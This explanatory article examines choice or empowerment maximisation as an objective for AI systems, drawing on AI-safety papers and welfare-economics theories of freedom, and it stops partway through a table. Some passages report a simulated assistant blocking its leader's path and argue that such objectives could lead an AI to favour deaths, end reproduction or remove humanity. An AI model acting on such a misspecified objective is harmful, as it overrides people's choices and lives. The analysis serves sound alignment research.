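# Maximising human freedom of choice as an AI objective: counting options and valuing lives

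## The proposal to make human choice the goal of an AI

Choice maximisation is a proposed objective for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI with this objective picks actions that increase how much people are able to do. It does not need to know what anyone wants. For example, if a person stands in front of a locked door, the AI unlocks it and leaves the person to decide whether to walk through. Researchers in robotics, machine learning and AI safety have developed several versions of the idea, and some have tested theirs in simulated worlds.

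Much of the proposal's appeal is that the alternative is hard. An AI that serves people's wants has to find out what they are, and Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, doubt that it can do so reliably. People's goals change, and the same behaviour can fit different goals. A man who takes the bus may be saving money, may dislike driving, or may have lost his licence, and an AI can't tell which by watching him board.

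Some researchers answer this difficulty with "assistance games", in which the AI starts out unsure of a person's utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much the person wants them) and learns it as the two interact. Heitzig and Potham object that this method works only if a true utility function exists and the AI can identify it. Their own AI needs a model of how the world responds to actions and a model of how people would behave if they had a given goal, but it does not estimate which goal they actually have. They set out to explore the hypothesis that such an AI would be both safe and useful.

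### Where the idea comes from

Development economists had a similar idea much earlier. *Human Development Report 1990* (1990), the first annual report in the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) series, describes development as "a process of enlarging people's choices". It treats income as a means, since people can spend it on medicine or on narcotics. The most critical choices, in its view, are to live a long and healthy life, to get an education and to have the resources for a decent standard of living. Additional choices include political freedom, human rights and self-respect. Long life ranks so high partly because people need time to carry out their other plans. UNDP considered what people do with their choices to be their own concern, and added that no one can guarantee happiness.

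UNDP also ran into problems that an AI designer would face. Its index combined life expectancy, literacy and purchasing power, and UNDP admitted that nobody had yet designed a quantitative measure of freedom. It also admitted that national averages hide the gaps between people. In its example, Panama ranked first of four countries by national income per head in 1987, followed by Brazil, Malaysia and Costa Rica. When UNDP corrected the figures for purchasing power and inequality, the order reversed.

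The economist Amartya Sen was on the panel of consultants for that volume. Heitzig and Potham say their measure was inspired by his "capability approach", which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

Salge and Polani (2017) came to the idea from robotics. Their paper, *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, starts with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which forbid a robot to harm a human, tell it to obey, and tell it to protect itself where the first two laws allow. They expected most people to agree with the sentiment behind the laws, but worried that robots cannot apply them, because they depend on words such as "harm", and even human lawyers argue over what counts as harm.

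Salge and Polani replaced the words with a number called empowerment, which Polani, Alexander Klyubin and Chrystopher Nehaniv had introduced in 2005. It is roughly the maximum amount of information that a person's actions can carry into the later state of the world. A robot that protects its human partner's empowerment has a reason to keep the partner from injury, since injured people can do less. Salge and Polani quote the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster's maxim, "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices". They did not offer empowerment as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they ranked it behind the robot's assigned job.

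### Cannell's argument

Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) proposes making the empowerment of humans nearly the entire goal of a very capable AI. Cannell starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Health, wealth, knowledge and influence, for example, help people get whatever they ultimately want. Writers on AI safety usually cite the claim as a warning, because it implies that an AI with almost any goal would seek power for itself. Cannell also draws a hopeful conclusion from it. If power serves nearly any set of values, then an AI can serve people's values without a detailed model of them, because it "simply needs to empower us."

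A selfish AI that sought its own power would need a way to estimate that power and a model of the world that includes itself and others. According to Cannell, an altruistic AI would need both too, but would estimate other people's power instead. Most technical objections to the altruistic AI therefore apply equally to the selfish one, which people already fear is feasible. He adds that the values that differ most from empowerment are also the most likely to change over time, so a designer who fixed them in an AI today could be making a mistake permanent.

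Cannell cites as evidence experiments that Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues published in 2021. They placed an assistant in a small grid world with a "leader" and rewarded it for the number of states the leader could reach. The assistant opened a door for the leader. When it planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way so that the leader could get to a reward at the end of a tunnel, although it had no information about the leader's rewards. When it planned less far ahead, it stood in the leader's path to steer the leader away from the tunnel, where few moves were possible. In a game of tag, assistants trained this way protected their leader better than those trained by direct supervision.

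These are toy worlds, but Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to assist humans without inferring rewards*, have since trained assistants on a related objective in more complex settings, again without reasoning about what the person intends. The blocked tunnel still seems the most instructive result, because the same objective that led the assistant to open a door also led it, when it looked less far ahead, to take away the choice the leader was about to make.

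A reader raised the same difficulty in the discussion beneath Cannell's essay, objecting that an AI that aims to make a person powerful would have him accumulate resources and never spend them. Cannell largely agreed that long-term empowerment favours saving over spending, and suggested that the AI could use learned human values for the short term. That is a sensible repair, but the AI would again have to find out what people want, at least for the near future, and the proposal was attractive because it avoided that task.

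### From one person to many

Cannell left open how an AI should add up the power of different people. Heitzig and Potham (2025) address that problem in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They replace empowerment with goal-attainment power, the effective number of possible goals that a person could attain, and combine everyone's scores with a formula that gives the most weight to the people with the least power. Their 2026 paper rebuilds this answer from explicit axioms.

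The proposed measure is based on the chance that a person would reach a goal, which can never exceed 1, so nobody gets extra weight by wanting things more intensely. This is useful for comparing people because it rules out what philosophers call a utility monster, a being whose enormous satisfactions outweigh everyone else's needs.

In their theoretical 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham analyse simple models, leave empirical validation to a companion paper, and call for independent researchers to attack the entire approach. Near the end, they mention that questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large contexts. Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. An AI with enough influence over medicine, war or the cost of raising children would change who exists,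 so its objective would have to score those outcomes.

### Three people and their options

A small example is enough to show the difficulty. The numbers are an illustration and come from no published source.

An *option* is something a person can bring about if she chooses to. Her *option set* contains all the options she has at one time, and the *raw count* is the number of options in it. Suppose Ada has 2 options, Ben has 8 and Cara has 1,024. Ada might be a prisoner who can eat her supper or refuse it, while Cara has health, money and a passport.

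Most of the AI literature measures choice in *bits*, the base-2 logarithm of the number of options. This is the number of yes-or-no decisions needed to single out one option. Ada has 1 bit, Ben has 3 and Cara has 10. A person with a single option has 0 bits, since there is nothing to decide. Each doubling adds one bit, whoever gets it, so going from one option to two counts as much as going from 1,024 to 2,048. UNDP took the logarithm of income for a similar reason, which is that extra money does less and less to extend what people are capable of.

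The choice of unit matters. Cara has 99 per cent of the options by raw count but 71 per cent of the bits, so an AI that adds up raw counts will have little reason to take Ada into account.

An *aggregation rule* is the formula that combines many people's scores into the one score the AI tries to raise. It might take the total (14 bits here), the average (about 4.67 bits) or the smallest individual score (Ada's 1 bit). Giving Ada new options can raise all three, but a death or birth can raise one and lower another.

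### Killing, births and a world without people

Would an AI with this objective permit killing? Would it press for more births? Would it do best by removing humanity?

Killing looks like the easiest case, because death ends all of a person's choices. By Cannell's measure, an agent who is about to die has almost no empowerment left. In *Optimizing for Agency?* (2024), a question on an AI discussion forum, the same intuition leads to a world where no one can kill or harm another without full consent, and where all conscious beings, including fish, are practically immortal. An odd consequence is that people might be unable to die when they wish to, or even to sleep, since a sleeper has less agency than someone awake. The post expresses the hope that people could still give up agency voluntarily.

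The reasoning so far concerns one person at a time. When an AI combines several people's scores, it may weigh one person's loss against other people's gains. Suppose that Ada's death would double Cara's options, perhaps because Cara gets resources that had kept Ada alive. The table compares that case with two others. Because a dead person has no options and zero has no logarithm, the example gives her 0 bits if she stays on the list of people whose scores the AI combines.

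| Case | Total raw count | Total bits | Average bits | Smallest score in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three alive | 1,034 | 14 | 4.67 | 1 |
| Ada dies and stays on the list; Cara's options double | 2,056 | 14 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Ada dies and leaves the list; nobody gains | 1,032 | 13 | 6.5 | 3 |
| A child is born with 4 options | 1,038 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Ada's death for Cara's benefit greatly increases the total raw count of options. The total in bits stays the same because Cara gains as much as Ada loses, but it would have risen to 15 if the death had quadrupled Cara's options. An AI that protects the smallest score refuses the trade if Ada stays on the list after she dies. If she is removed, the smallest score rises from 1 bit to 3, and the same rule favours her death.

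A birth raises any total as long as the child has more than one option and takes nothing from the others. The average goes down in this example, because the child's 4 options are only 2 bits. Cannell thinks that an AI told to empower a fixed set of humans might try to end reproduction, which uses far more of their resources than sex does. He expects that pressure to weaken as the target widens towards humanity in general. He also finds it plausible that an empowering AI would aim for people to move their minds onto computers and for the biological population to shrink.

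The worry about removing humanity is clearest when the AI maximises the average. When Ada dies and leaves the list, the average rises from 4.67 bits to 6.5, although no living person can do anything new. If Ben is removed as well, it rises to 10. Maximising the total seems at first to give the AI the opposite incentive, because each person who disappears lowers the total, and a world without people has a total of zero.

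The goal of "more human choice" can therefore produce very different AIs, depending on four parts of the objective. The first is how the AI counts one person's options, including how it decides whether two options are really the same. The second is the aggregation rule, which combines people's individual scores. The third is the *counted population*, the people whose options enter the score, which might include only the living, everyone alive when the AI started, or everyone who might ever live. The fourth is how strongly the AI favours high-scoring actions. Heitzig and Potham design their AI to favour these actions without always taking the highest-scoring one, because errors in its model or gaps in the measure will make some actions seem to empower people when they don't.

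## Counting one person's options

The figures for Ada, Ben and Cara rest on the assumption that an AI can list what a person is able to do and then count the options. Welfare economists have debated since the 1980s whether such a count measures freedom of choice. They usually take the list as given and ask when one set of options offers more freedom than another.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

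Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking option sets, which they considered plausible:

- *No Choice*: all sets with a single option offer the same freedom. Someone who can only take the train has no choice, and neither has someone who can only drive.
- *Monotonicity*: two options together offer more freedom than either one alone.
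- *Independence*: if the same new option joins two sets that both lacked it, the order of the two sets does not change.

The ranking must also be transitive, which means that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one ranking of finite sets meets all these conditions. It puts the set with more options first and treats sets of equal size as tied.

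The proof first shows that all pairs of options tie. For any four options a, b, c and d, No Choice implies that {a} ties with {c}. Adding b to both shows, by Independence, that {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ties with {c, d}, even though they have no options in common.

The set {b, c, d} shares an option with both {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}. Removing b from {a, b, c} and {b, c, d} leaves two pairs, which tie because all pairs do, and putting b back preserves the tie. Removing d from {b, c, d} and {d, e, f} shows in the same way that those two sets tie. So all sets of three tie with one another, and the same argument extends to sets of four, five and so on.

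The rest of the proof shows that larger sets rank above smaller ones. Monotonicity ranks {a, b} above {a}. Adding c to both sets preserves the order, so {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. Since all pairs rank equally, any set of three ranks above any pair. Repeating the argument covers every other size.

The theorem ranks option sets but doesn't measure how much freedom each one gives. Raw counts and bits rank one person's option sets in the same order, so the theorem gives a designer no reason to prefer either, although the choice matters a great deal once an AI compares gains to different people. The theorem also covers only finite sets. A shopper who can buy any amount of petrol within a budget has infinitely many options, and Pattanaik and Xu later studied measures such as volume for sets like this.

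In their summary they call counting a "naive principle", and they did not present the result as a recommendation. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, reports that they thought of the result as a sort of impossibility theorem. If the only ranking that satisfies three plausible axioms is too crude to accept, at least one of the axioms must be rejected, and they suspected Independence.

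### Where the count goes wrong

In their transport example, No Choice implies that having only a train offers the same freedom as having only a blue car. If a red car is added to both sets, Independence implies that {train, red car} offers exactly as much freedom as {blue car, red car}, although most people would think that a traveller gains more from having a train and a car than from having two colours of car. Counting red and blue buses as separate options causes the same problem, since an AI that maximised the raw count could double a town's bus options by repainting half the fleet.

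The number of options also depends on which differences between them count, and this problem is harder to attribute to an axiom. Suppose a woman can take or leave an apple, which gives her 2 options, or 1 bit. An AI then cuts the apple into eighths. If each combination of pieces she could take counts as a separate option, she now has 2⁸ = 256 options, or 8 bits. If only the number of pieces matters, she has 9 options, or about 3.2 bits. If it only matters whether she eats some apple, she still has 2. If she wanted a whole apple to draw, the AI has removed that option.

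The theorem has no rule of *individuation*, which would decide when two options are different. Pattanaik and Xu start from a list of distinct options, so their axioms can't show that 256 is the wrong number. But once a designer accepts that list, under Independence each new combination of apple slices matters as much as a new way to earn a living.

Amartya Sen attacked the No Choice axiom with the example of a walk home from the office. In one case he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk. He has one option in each case, so under the axiom both give him equal freedom. Sen thought it absurd to say he has as much effective freedom when he has to hop, since he would much rather walk.

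He also asked about very bad options. Potoms and Lauwers (2012), in *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences*, describe a person with twelve equally good options who then gets a thirteenth, being beheaded at dawn, an example they credit to Sen. The count rises from 12 to 13. Pattanaik and Xu themselves wrote in 1998 that even people who value freedom for its own sake would not normally call this an increase in freedom. Monotonicity fails here, because together with Independence it implies that every extra option adds freedom.

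The thirteenth option adds only about 0.12 bits, but an extra option adds much more for someone who has few. A prisoner whose only option is to stay in his cell has 0 bits. If the AI offers him execution as an alternative, he has 1 bit, and he gains as much as Cara does when her options double. An AI that counts this way and gives extra weight to the least free would have an easy and horrible way to raise its score. A bare count of options also goes up when someone acquires a means of killing a neighbour.

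The philosopher Charles Taylor made a related complaint in his 1979 essay *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*. He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Londoners had to stop at lights every day, while only a minority worshipped in public. If freedom depends on the number of acts that a government restricts, Albania might count as the freer country. Taylor concluded that people judge restrictions by their significance, and that religion is more significant than an uninterrupted drive.

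Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, shows that the equal weights behind the Albanian result come from No Choice. Sets can be ranked by giving each option x a positive weight α(x) and adding up the weights of each set's members. This ranking satisfies Monotonicity and Independence whatever the weights are. It satisfies No Choice only when all the weights are equal, and then it is the same as counting. Someone who agrees with Taylor could therefore drop No Choice and give public worship a thousand times the weight of driving through a junction without stopping, but somebody would have to choose that number. Klemisch-Ahlert suggests using the weights to reduce the influence of options that are unacceptable on grounds such as human rights, which is a moral judgement.

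### Similarity and diversity

If the red car adds little because it resembles the blue one, an obvious fix is to measure similarity. In 2000, Pattanaik and Xu did this by assuming that a person can judge whether any two options are similar. They sorted each set into the fewest possible groups of similar options and counted the groups. The two cars form one group, while the train and the car form two.

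This works for the cars, but it allows no degrees of similarity. Van Hees objects that some differences are much bigger than others. A bus has far more in common with a train than a glass of wine does. If the measure classes all three as dissimilar, a train and a bus offer as much freedom as a train and a glass of wine.

Klemisch-Ahlert measures freedom geometrically, treating each option as a point in a space whose axes are measurable characteristics, such as quantities of goods. A new option adds freedom only if it extends the range of the existing ones, which means it must lie outside their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all.

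Van Hees tests this on freedom of speech, with opinions arranged on a line from left to right. By this measure, a country that allows only the two most extreme opinions has as much freedom of speech as one that allows those two and everything in between. It has more than a country that allows every opinion except those at the far right. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted that the first two countries are equally free, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on which extremes are permitted. Most people would probably find this strange, since moderates in the first country could not express their views. Klemisch-Ahlert also looked at ways to combine the range of a set with the number of its members, but a designer then has to decide which takes priority when the two conflict.

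Measuring the distance between options seems to offer more detail, and van Hees tried to build such a measure into the Independence axiom. In his version, if two sets offer equal freedom and the same new option is added to both, the set further from that option then offers more freedom. If one set already offers more freedom, it still does after the addition, provided the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. The most familiar way to measure the distance between an option and a set is to use the distance to the set's nearest member.

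The result is a contradiction. For example, the options might be holidays in Greece lasting one, two, three or four weeks. By No Choice, {1} ties with {4}. If we add the three-week holiday to both, {1, 3} beats {3, 4}, because three weeks is two weeks away from {1} but only one week away from {4}. Adding the two-week holiday preserves this ranking, because it is one week away from the nearest member of each set, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. But we could also start from the tie and add the holidays in the opposite order. The two-week holiday is further from {4} than from {1}, so {2, 4} beats {1, 2}. The three-week holiday is one week away from the nearest member of each of these sets, so {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}. Each three-holiday set then offers more freedom than the other, which is impossible. Van Hees got a similar contradiction using the furthest member, and impossibility results for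 every way of extending the distance that he examined.

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe avoided these contradictions in 2002 by scoring attributes. A set's diversity is the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one of its members has, with each attribute counted once. Suppose the attributes are "car", "rail", "red" and "blue". The set {blue car, red car} scores car + red + blue, while {train, red car} scores car + red + rail. The train therefore adds more freedom than the blue car if, and only if, the designer gave "rail" a higher value than "blue".

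Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, doubt that anyone could supply such precise values even for animals. Biologists would probably agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon do, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. Bervoets and Gravel therefore need only a ranking of pairs by how dissimilar they are, and they derive a rule that compares sets by their two most dissimilar members. They acknowledge that the rule has an odd consequence. If walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, the rule treats a person who can do only those two as having as diverse a choice as a person who can also cycle and drive.

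They also criticise the entropy index that ecologists use, which is closely related to measuring choice in bits, because it depends only on how individuals are divided among species. A world divided equally between two species of fly therefore scores the same as one divided equally between chimpanzees and seahorses. Bits have the same limitation when an AI uses them to measure options, because taking a logarithm doesn't distinguish a new career from a new colour of bus.

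An AI cannot judge how similar two options are from physical measurements alone. A Bible and a Quran in matching covers are almost the same physical object, but many people care deeply about the choice between them. To know that the difference in text matters more than a difference in binding, the AI has to know something about what people value.

### Options that somebody might want

Other writers bring in preferences directly. The standard approach in economics, indirect utility, judges an option set by the option the person most prefers. The beheading then adds nothing, but neither does any other option the person would not choose, so someone who can only do her favourite thing loses nothing by having no alternative. Potoms and Lauwers soften this by comparing the best options first and, if they are equally good, counting how many options tie for best. In their example, the person's score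 stays at twelve when the thirteenth option is added, but she would lose freedom if one of the good twelve were removed. To use their rule, however, an AI would have to know how the person ranks the options, and Heitzig and Potham want to avoid needing that information.

Peter Jones and Robert Sugden offered a less demanding alternative in 1982. They use the preferences a reasonable person might have in someone's position, whatever that individual prefers. An option is "significant" in a set if at least one reasonable person would strictly prefer it to every other option in the set. If someone can either walk or hop home, only walking is significant, because no reasonable person would prefer to hop.

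They found that this conflicts with No Choice. Suppose that adding a significant option always increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one makes no difference. Walking is significant, so adding it to {hop} means that {walk, hop} offers more freedom than {hop}. Hopping is insignificant, so adding it to {walk} means that {walk, hop} offers the same freedom as {walk}. {walk} therefore offers more freedom than {hop}, but under No Choice the two are equal. Anyone who accepts both rules about adding options has to agree with Sen that some single options offer more freedom than others.

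Sugden later argued against the rule that adding a significant option always increases freedom. John Stuart Mill held that choice is valuable because it exercises people's judgement. If so, adding an obviously better option to three evenly matched ones may make a person's choice less valuable, since she had plenty to think about before and may now have nothing. An AI that improved people's best option could in this sense reduce their freedom.

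In 1998 Pattanaik and Xu turned the idea into a count. One of their rules counts only the options in a set that are best according to at least one reasonable preference, which excludes the beheading and inferior versions of other options. Puppe and Xu use a related test in *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*. They call an option "essential" in a set if removing it would reduce freedom. To compare two sets, they pool all the options, find the essential ones in the pool, and count how many of those each set contains. When every option is essential, this is the same as counting all the options in each set.

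Their rule can rank sets of options in a cycle. Suppose the options are three slow trains, an express, a coach and a ferry. Every reasonable traveller prefers the express to any slow train, but they disagree about which slow train is best, and some would prefer the coach or the ferry to everything else. The rule ranks the three slow trains above the coach and the ferry, by three essential options to two, and the coach and the ferry above the express, by two to one. But it ranks the express above the three slow trains, by one to nil, since nobody would take a slow train with the express available. If an AI could give a town only one of these three sets, the rule would rank another set above whichever it chose. The simpler 1998 count avoids the cycle because it scores each set separately, but it ranks the three slow trains above the express, which everybody prefers to them.

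The measure also depends on whose preferences count as reasonable. Puppe and Xu suggest that these might be one person's different points of view, the preferences of everyone in her society, or all those that a reasonable person could conceivably have. If an AI consults everybody in a large society, someone will prefer almost any option, so the rule comes close to counting every option again, perhaps including the beheading. A narrow list disadvantages people with unusual aims. Jones and Sugden's approach allows a person's own preferences to be missing from the list, so an AI that used it could take away the one thing she wants most without lowering her score.

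These repairs are easier than learning what each person wants, because a designer can decide that rail matters more than the colour blue, or that no reasonable person would choose beheading, without knowing anything about Ada in particular. But these are judgements about which choices matter, and the AI would apply them to everyone. Part of the attraction of maximising choice was that nobody would have to build such judgements into the machine. Heitzig and Potham's measure counts attainable goals instead of options, so someone must still decide which goals to put on the list.

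### Measuring freedom without values

The philosopher Ian Carter rejects these repairs. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) he argues that how much freedom a person has is distinct from how valuable her options are. Van Hees agrees that preferences help determine the value of freedom but are not needed to measure its amount. On this view, Sen is equally free whether he may only hop or only walk, and he is better off walking for a reason other than having more freedom.

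Carter still thinks the amount of freedom matters. He claims that freedom has "non-specific value", meaning that having options is good apart from the value of any particular option, partly because people cannot foresee which ones they will need. Cannell's argument for an empowering AI relies on much the same idea.

A value-free measure still needs a rule for what counts as one act. Hillel Steiner proposed listing acts and dividing the number a person is free to perform by the total number of free and unfree acts on the list, but this doesn't settle how to write the list. Carter measures the physical extent of possible action in space and time. This handles the apple sensibly, because cutting it into eighths barely changes what a person's body can do. It may also answer Taylor, because a red light delays a driver for a minute, while a ban on religion prevents services, schools, processions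 and church building year after year, which may add up to a much larger volume of action.

If the measure gives the right answer about Albania, it does so because religious practice happens to take up a lot of space and time. A ban on one short prayer would hardly register, even if believers considered it the centre of their lives. Marking a ballot paper would also count for little, since it is a smaller movement than shifting a chair. Carter's defenders can reply that the prayer's importance is a matter of its value, not of how much freedom people have. That position is consistent for a theory of measurement, but it is more troubling in an AI that acts to increase the amount of freedom, because the AI would have no reason to protect the prayer.

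### How people rank option sets

Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked members of the public to make these comparisons. In March 2021 they surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about two identical men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who each needed a low-risk operation and four days of recovery in hospital. Their insurance plans gave them different hospitals to choose from. Each hospital had one rating for its staff, excluding doctors, and another for its comfort. The choice of hospital made no difference to the men's health.

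Participants saw 15 pairs of menus. For each pair they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and who had the better plan, all things considered. Some of the pairs correspond closely to the disputes above:

| Comparison | Larger menu gives more freedom | Larger menu is the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| Add a third hospital much like the first two | 72.9% | 52.2% |
| Add a third hospital unlike the first two | 75.3% | 59.5% |
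| Add a third hospital slightly worse than both | 66.9% | 40.7% |
| Add a very bad third hospital (staff 20%, comfort 30%) | 55.2% | 24.6% |
| Three mediocre hospitals against one excellent one | 68.5% | 15.9% |

Similarity made very little difference to the answers about freedom, although economists have spent decades trying to account for it. Quality made some difference. When each man had only one hospital and one hospital was clearly better, 55 per cent thought the men equally free, as No Choice requires, but 42 per cent agreed with Sen that the man with the better hospital was freer.

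Ferreira and colleagues then matched each participant to whichever of 23 theoretical rules best fitted their whole pattern of answers, allowing for random mistakes. On freedom, 68 per cent fitted a rule based mainly on the size of the menu, including 38 per cent who fitted simple counting. Another 11 per cent fitted rules based on the best option, and only 3 per cent fitted rules based on what reasonable people might prefer. Size-based rules were the most common in every country, from 57 per cent in Japan and China to 81 per cent in Portugal. The fastest quarter of participants were less likely to use counting, which suggests that people did not choose it just to save effort. The order of the questions had a modest effect. Simple counting fitted 42 per cent of participants when the freedom question came first, and 34 per cent when they had to pick the best hospital before answering it.

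Their judgements of the plans as a whole were different, with only 16 per cent fitting size-based rules, 37 per cent fitting rules based on the best option and 16 per cent fitting rules based on reasonable preferences. Many participants still gave freedom some weight of its own. Ferreira and colleagues looked at cases where a participant thought one menu offered more freedom but did not think its best hospital was any better. Participants judged the freer menu to be the better plan in 48 per cent of these cases, and 85 per cent of those who faced such a case did so at least once.

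These results suggest that many people separate the amount of freedom from its value, much as Carter does. After the very bad hospital was added, a majority thought the man with the longer menu was freer, but slightly more people preferred the plan without that hospital (28 per cent) than the plan with it (25 per cent). An AI that maximises the count could therefore give people more of what they call freedom and leave them with something they consider no better, or worse.

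The survey's scenarios were hypothetical, the menus had at most three hospitals, and the participants were judging other people's choices. How people use the word "freedom" does not settle what an AI ought to maximise. The participants also had an easier task than an AI would, because the researchers had already divided the options into named hospitals with two ratings each. An AI would have to use a model of the world to work out what each person is able to do.

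## How an AI would compute a person's options

To turn the predictions of a world model into a score for one person, an AI needs a rule. One such rule is empowerment, the number that Salge and Polani proposed for robots. It treats the world as a communication channel. The person's actions go in at one end, and the state of the world some time later comes out at the other. Someone who sees only the later state may be able to work out something about what she did. Her empowerment is what engineers call the capacity of this channel, measured in bits. In the notation of Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, slightly simplified, it is

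E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

Here H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state S, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left once the observer knows the person's action A. The maximum is over every way of assigning probabilities to the person's possible actions.

Suppose Ada has four buttons that each light a different lamp. If she presses them equally often, an observer is 2 bits uncertain about which lamp will light. Knowing which button she pressed removes all of that uncertainty, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If two of the buttons light the same lamp, there are three possible results, and making them equally likely gives the maximum of log2 3, or about 1.58 bits. If faulty wiring lights a random lamp whichever button she presses, her empowerment is 0 bits, no matter how many buttons there are.

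Counting results instead of actions removes some false options. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person to get through, and doors C and D lead to the same place. Opening B and C gives her all the empowerment available, so opening A and D as well would add nothing.

The designer also has to decide how far ahead the AI looks. A person on a grid who can stay still or move in four directions scores at most log2 5, or about 2.3 bits, after one step. Over several steps she can reach more squares, so her score rises unless she is in a dead end.

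### Estimating choice from behaviour

Calculating a person's options exactly requires a list of everything they could do and a simulator to try it all out, which soon becomes infeasible in large worlds. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) therefore uses three estimates that an assistant can make by watching the other agent. The first is the number of states the agent might reach within a set number of steps. The second is the entropy of its state after those steps, which is H(S) in the formula above. The third, which is much easier to compute, is the entropy of its next action. On a simple grid, all three gave low scores to a dead end and higher scores to open areas.

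These shortcuts can count random outcomes as choices. If a passenger sits in a car that picks one of four destinations at random, H(S) is 2 bits, although she controls nothing and her empowerment is 0. The entropy of the next action can instead understate choice, because it is 0 for someone who knows exactly what she wants and always does it, however many options she has.

*Learning to assist humans without inferring rewards* uses a measure with a similar weakness. Its "effective empowerment" is the information a person's actual behaviour carries about later states, rather than the most her actions could carry. This makes it much easier to learn from data. But under this definition, a woman who takes the train every morning without fail scores 0 bits on the platform, even if a bus and a taxi are waiting outside.

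To justify the measure, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an assistant that maximises effective empowerment over a long enough horizon guarantees the person a minimum level of success, averaged over the things she might want. One assumption is that she is equally likely to want any state of the world, such as being in a cupboard or being in the kitchen. This may be reasonable for a grid, but it is hard to believe about people.

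### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham think that a measure of power should reflect what a person can achieve, and that channel capacity doesn't clearly do so. Their measure, goal-attainment power, starts from a list of possible goals. Each goal is the set of states that would satisfy it. For example, "be in Paris on Friday" is the set of all states in which Ada is in Paris that day.

For each goal, the AI predicts how Ada would act if she had that goal and calculates C, her chance of attaining it, discounted for delay. C is 1 if the current state already satisfies the goal, and 0 if she can no longer attain it. Otherwise, C is its expected value one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. If Ada has a 90 per cent chance of attaining a goal in exactly two steps, and γ is 0.99, C is 0.9 × 0.99², or about 0.88.

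The AI then combines the goals into her power, I:

I = log2 of the sum of C^ζ over all possible goals

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so reliable goals count for more than uncertain ones. Suppose there are four final outcomes, each a possible goal, and ζ is 2. If Ada can pick either of two outcomes and be sure of getting it, the values of C are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so she has 1 bit. Now suppose she can only choose which of two coins to toss, where one coin decides between the first two outcomes and the other between the last two. She can reach any of the four goals with a chance of one half, so the squares add up to 4 × ¼ = 1, and she has 0 bits. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because her choice of coin still determines which pair the outcome comes from.

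The axioms behind the formula require ζ to be above 1 but don't fix its value. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2, partly for its symmetry. A person who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log2 k bits of power. If chance picks among the k outcomes and she can't influence the result, then with ζ = 2 she has minus log2 k bits. This symmetry is little evidence of how much people value reliability. These simplified cases count only final outcomes as goals, whereas the full theory requires every state to satisfy at least one possible goal, so that a person has always attained something and her power never falls below 0 bits.

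The preference for reliability is bad for people with difficult ambitions. When ζ is 2, a goal that Ada has a 10 per cent chance of attaining adds only 0.01 to the sum, while raising another goal from 90 per cent to 100 per cent adds 0.19. An AI could therefore increase her score by making sure that she catches her usual bus, even if this ended her one chance of an Olympic medal. Trades of this general kind follow from one of the axioms, under which moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.

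Some of the other axioms closely resemble the ones that led Pattanaik and Xu to simple counting. Every goal counts equally, and a goal that is equally attainable in two situations does not affect which of them ranks higher. When a person can attain k goals for certain and no others, her power is log2 k. In effect, Heitzig and Potham count goals instead of options and adjust the count for how likely she is to succeed.

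### How long the menu should be

That adjustment makes a practical difference when people make mistakes. An AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham model a person who wants one item on a menu of k and picks it with probability

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

where β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Her power is then

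I = log2 k + ζ log2 [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)]

As the menu gets longer, the first term rises and the second falls. Their sum peaks where 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), which rearranges to k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the peak is at about 19 options. The paper does not list the following figures, but they come from the same formula.

| Options on the menu | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Bits by simple count | Goal-attainment power in bits |
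|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 95% | 1 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 83% | 2.32 | 1.80 |
| 19 | 53% | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 17% | 6.64 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 9.97 | −1.36 |

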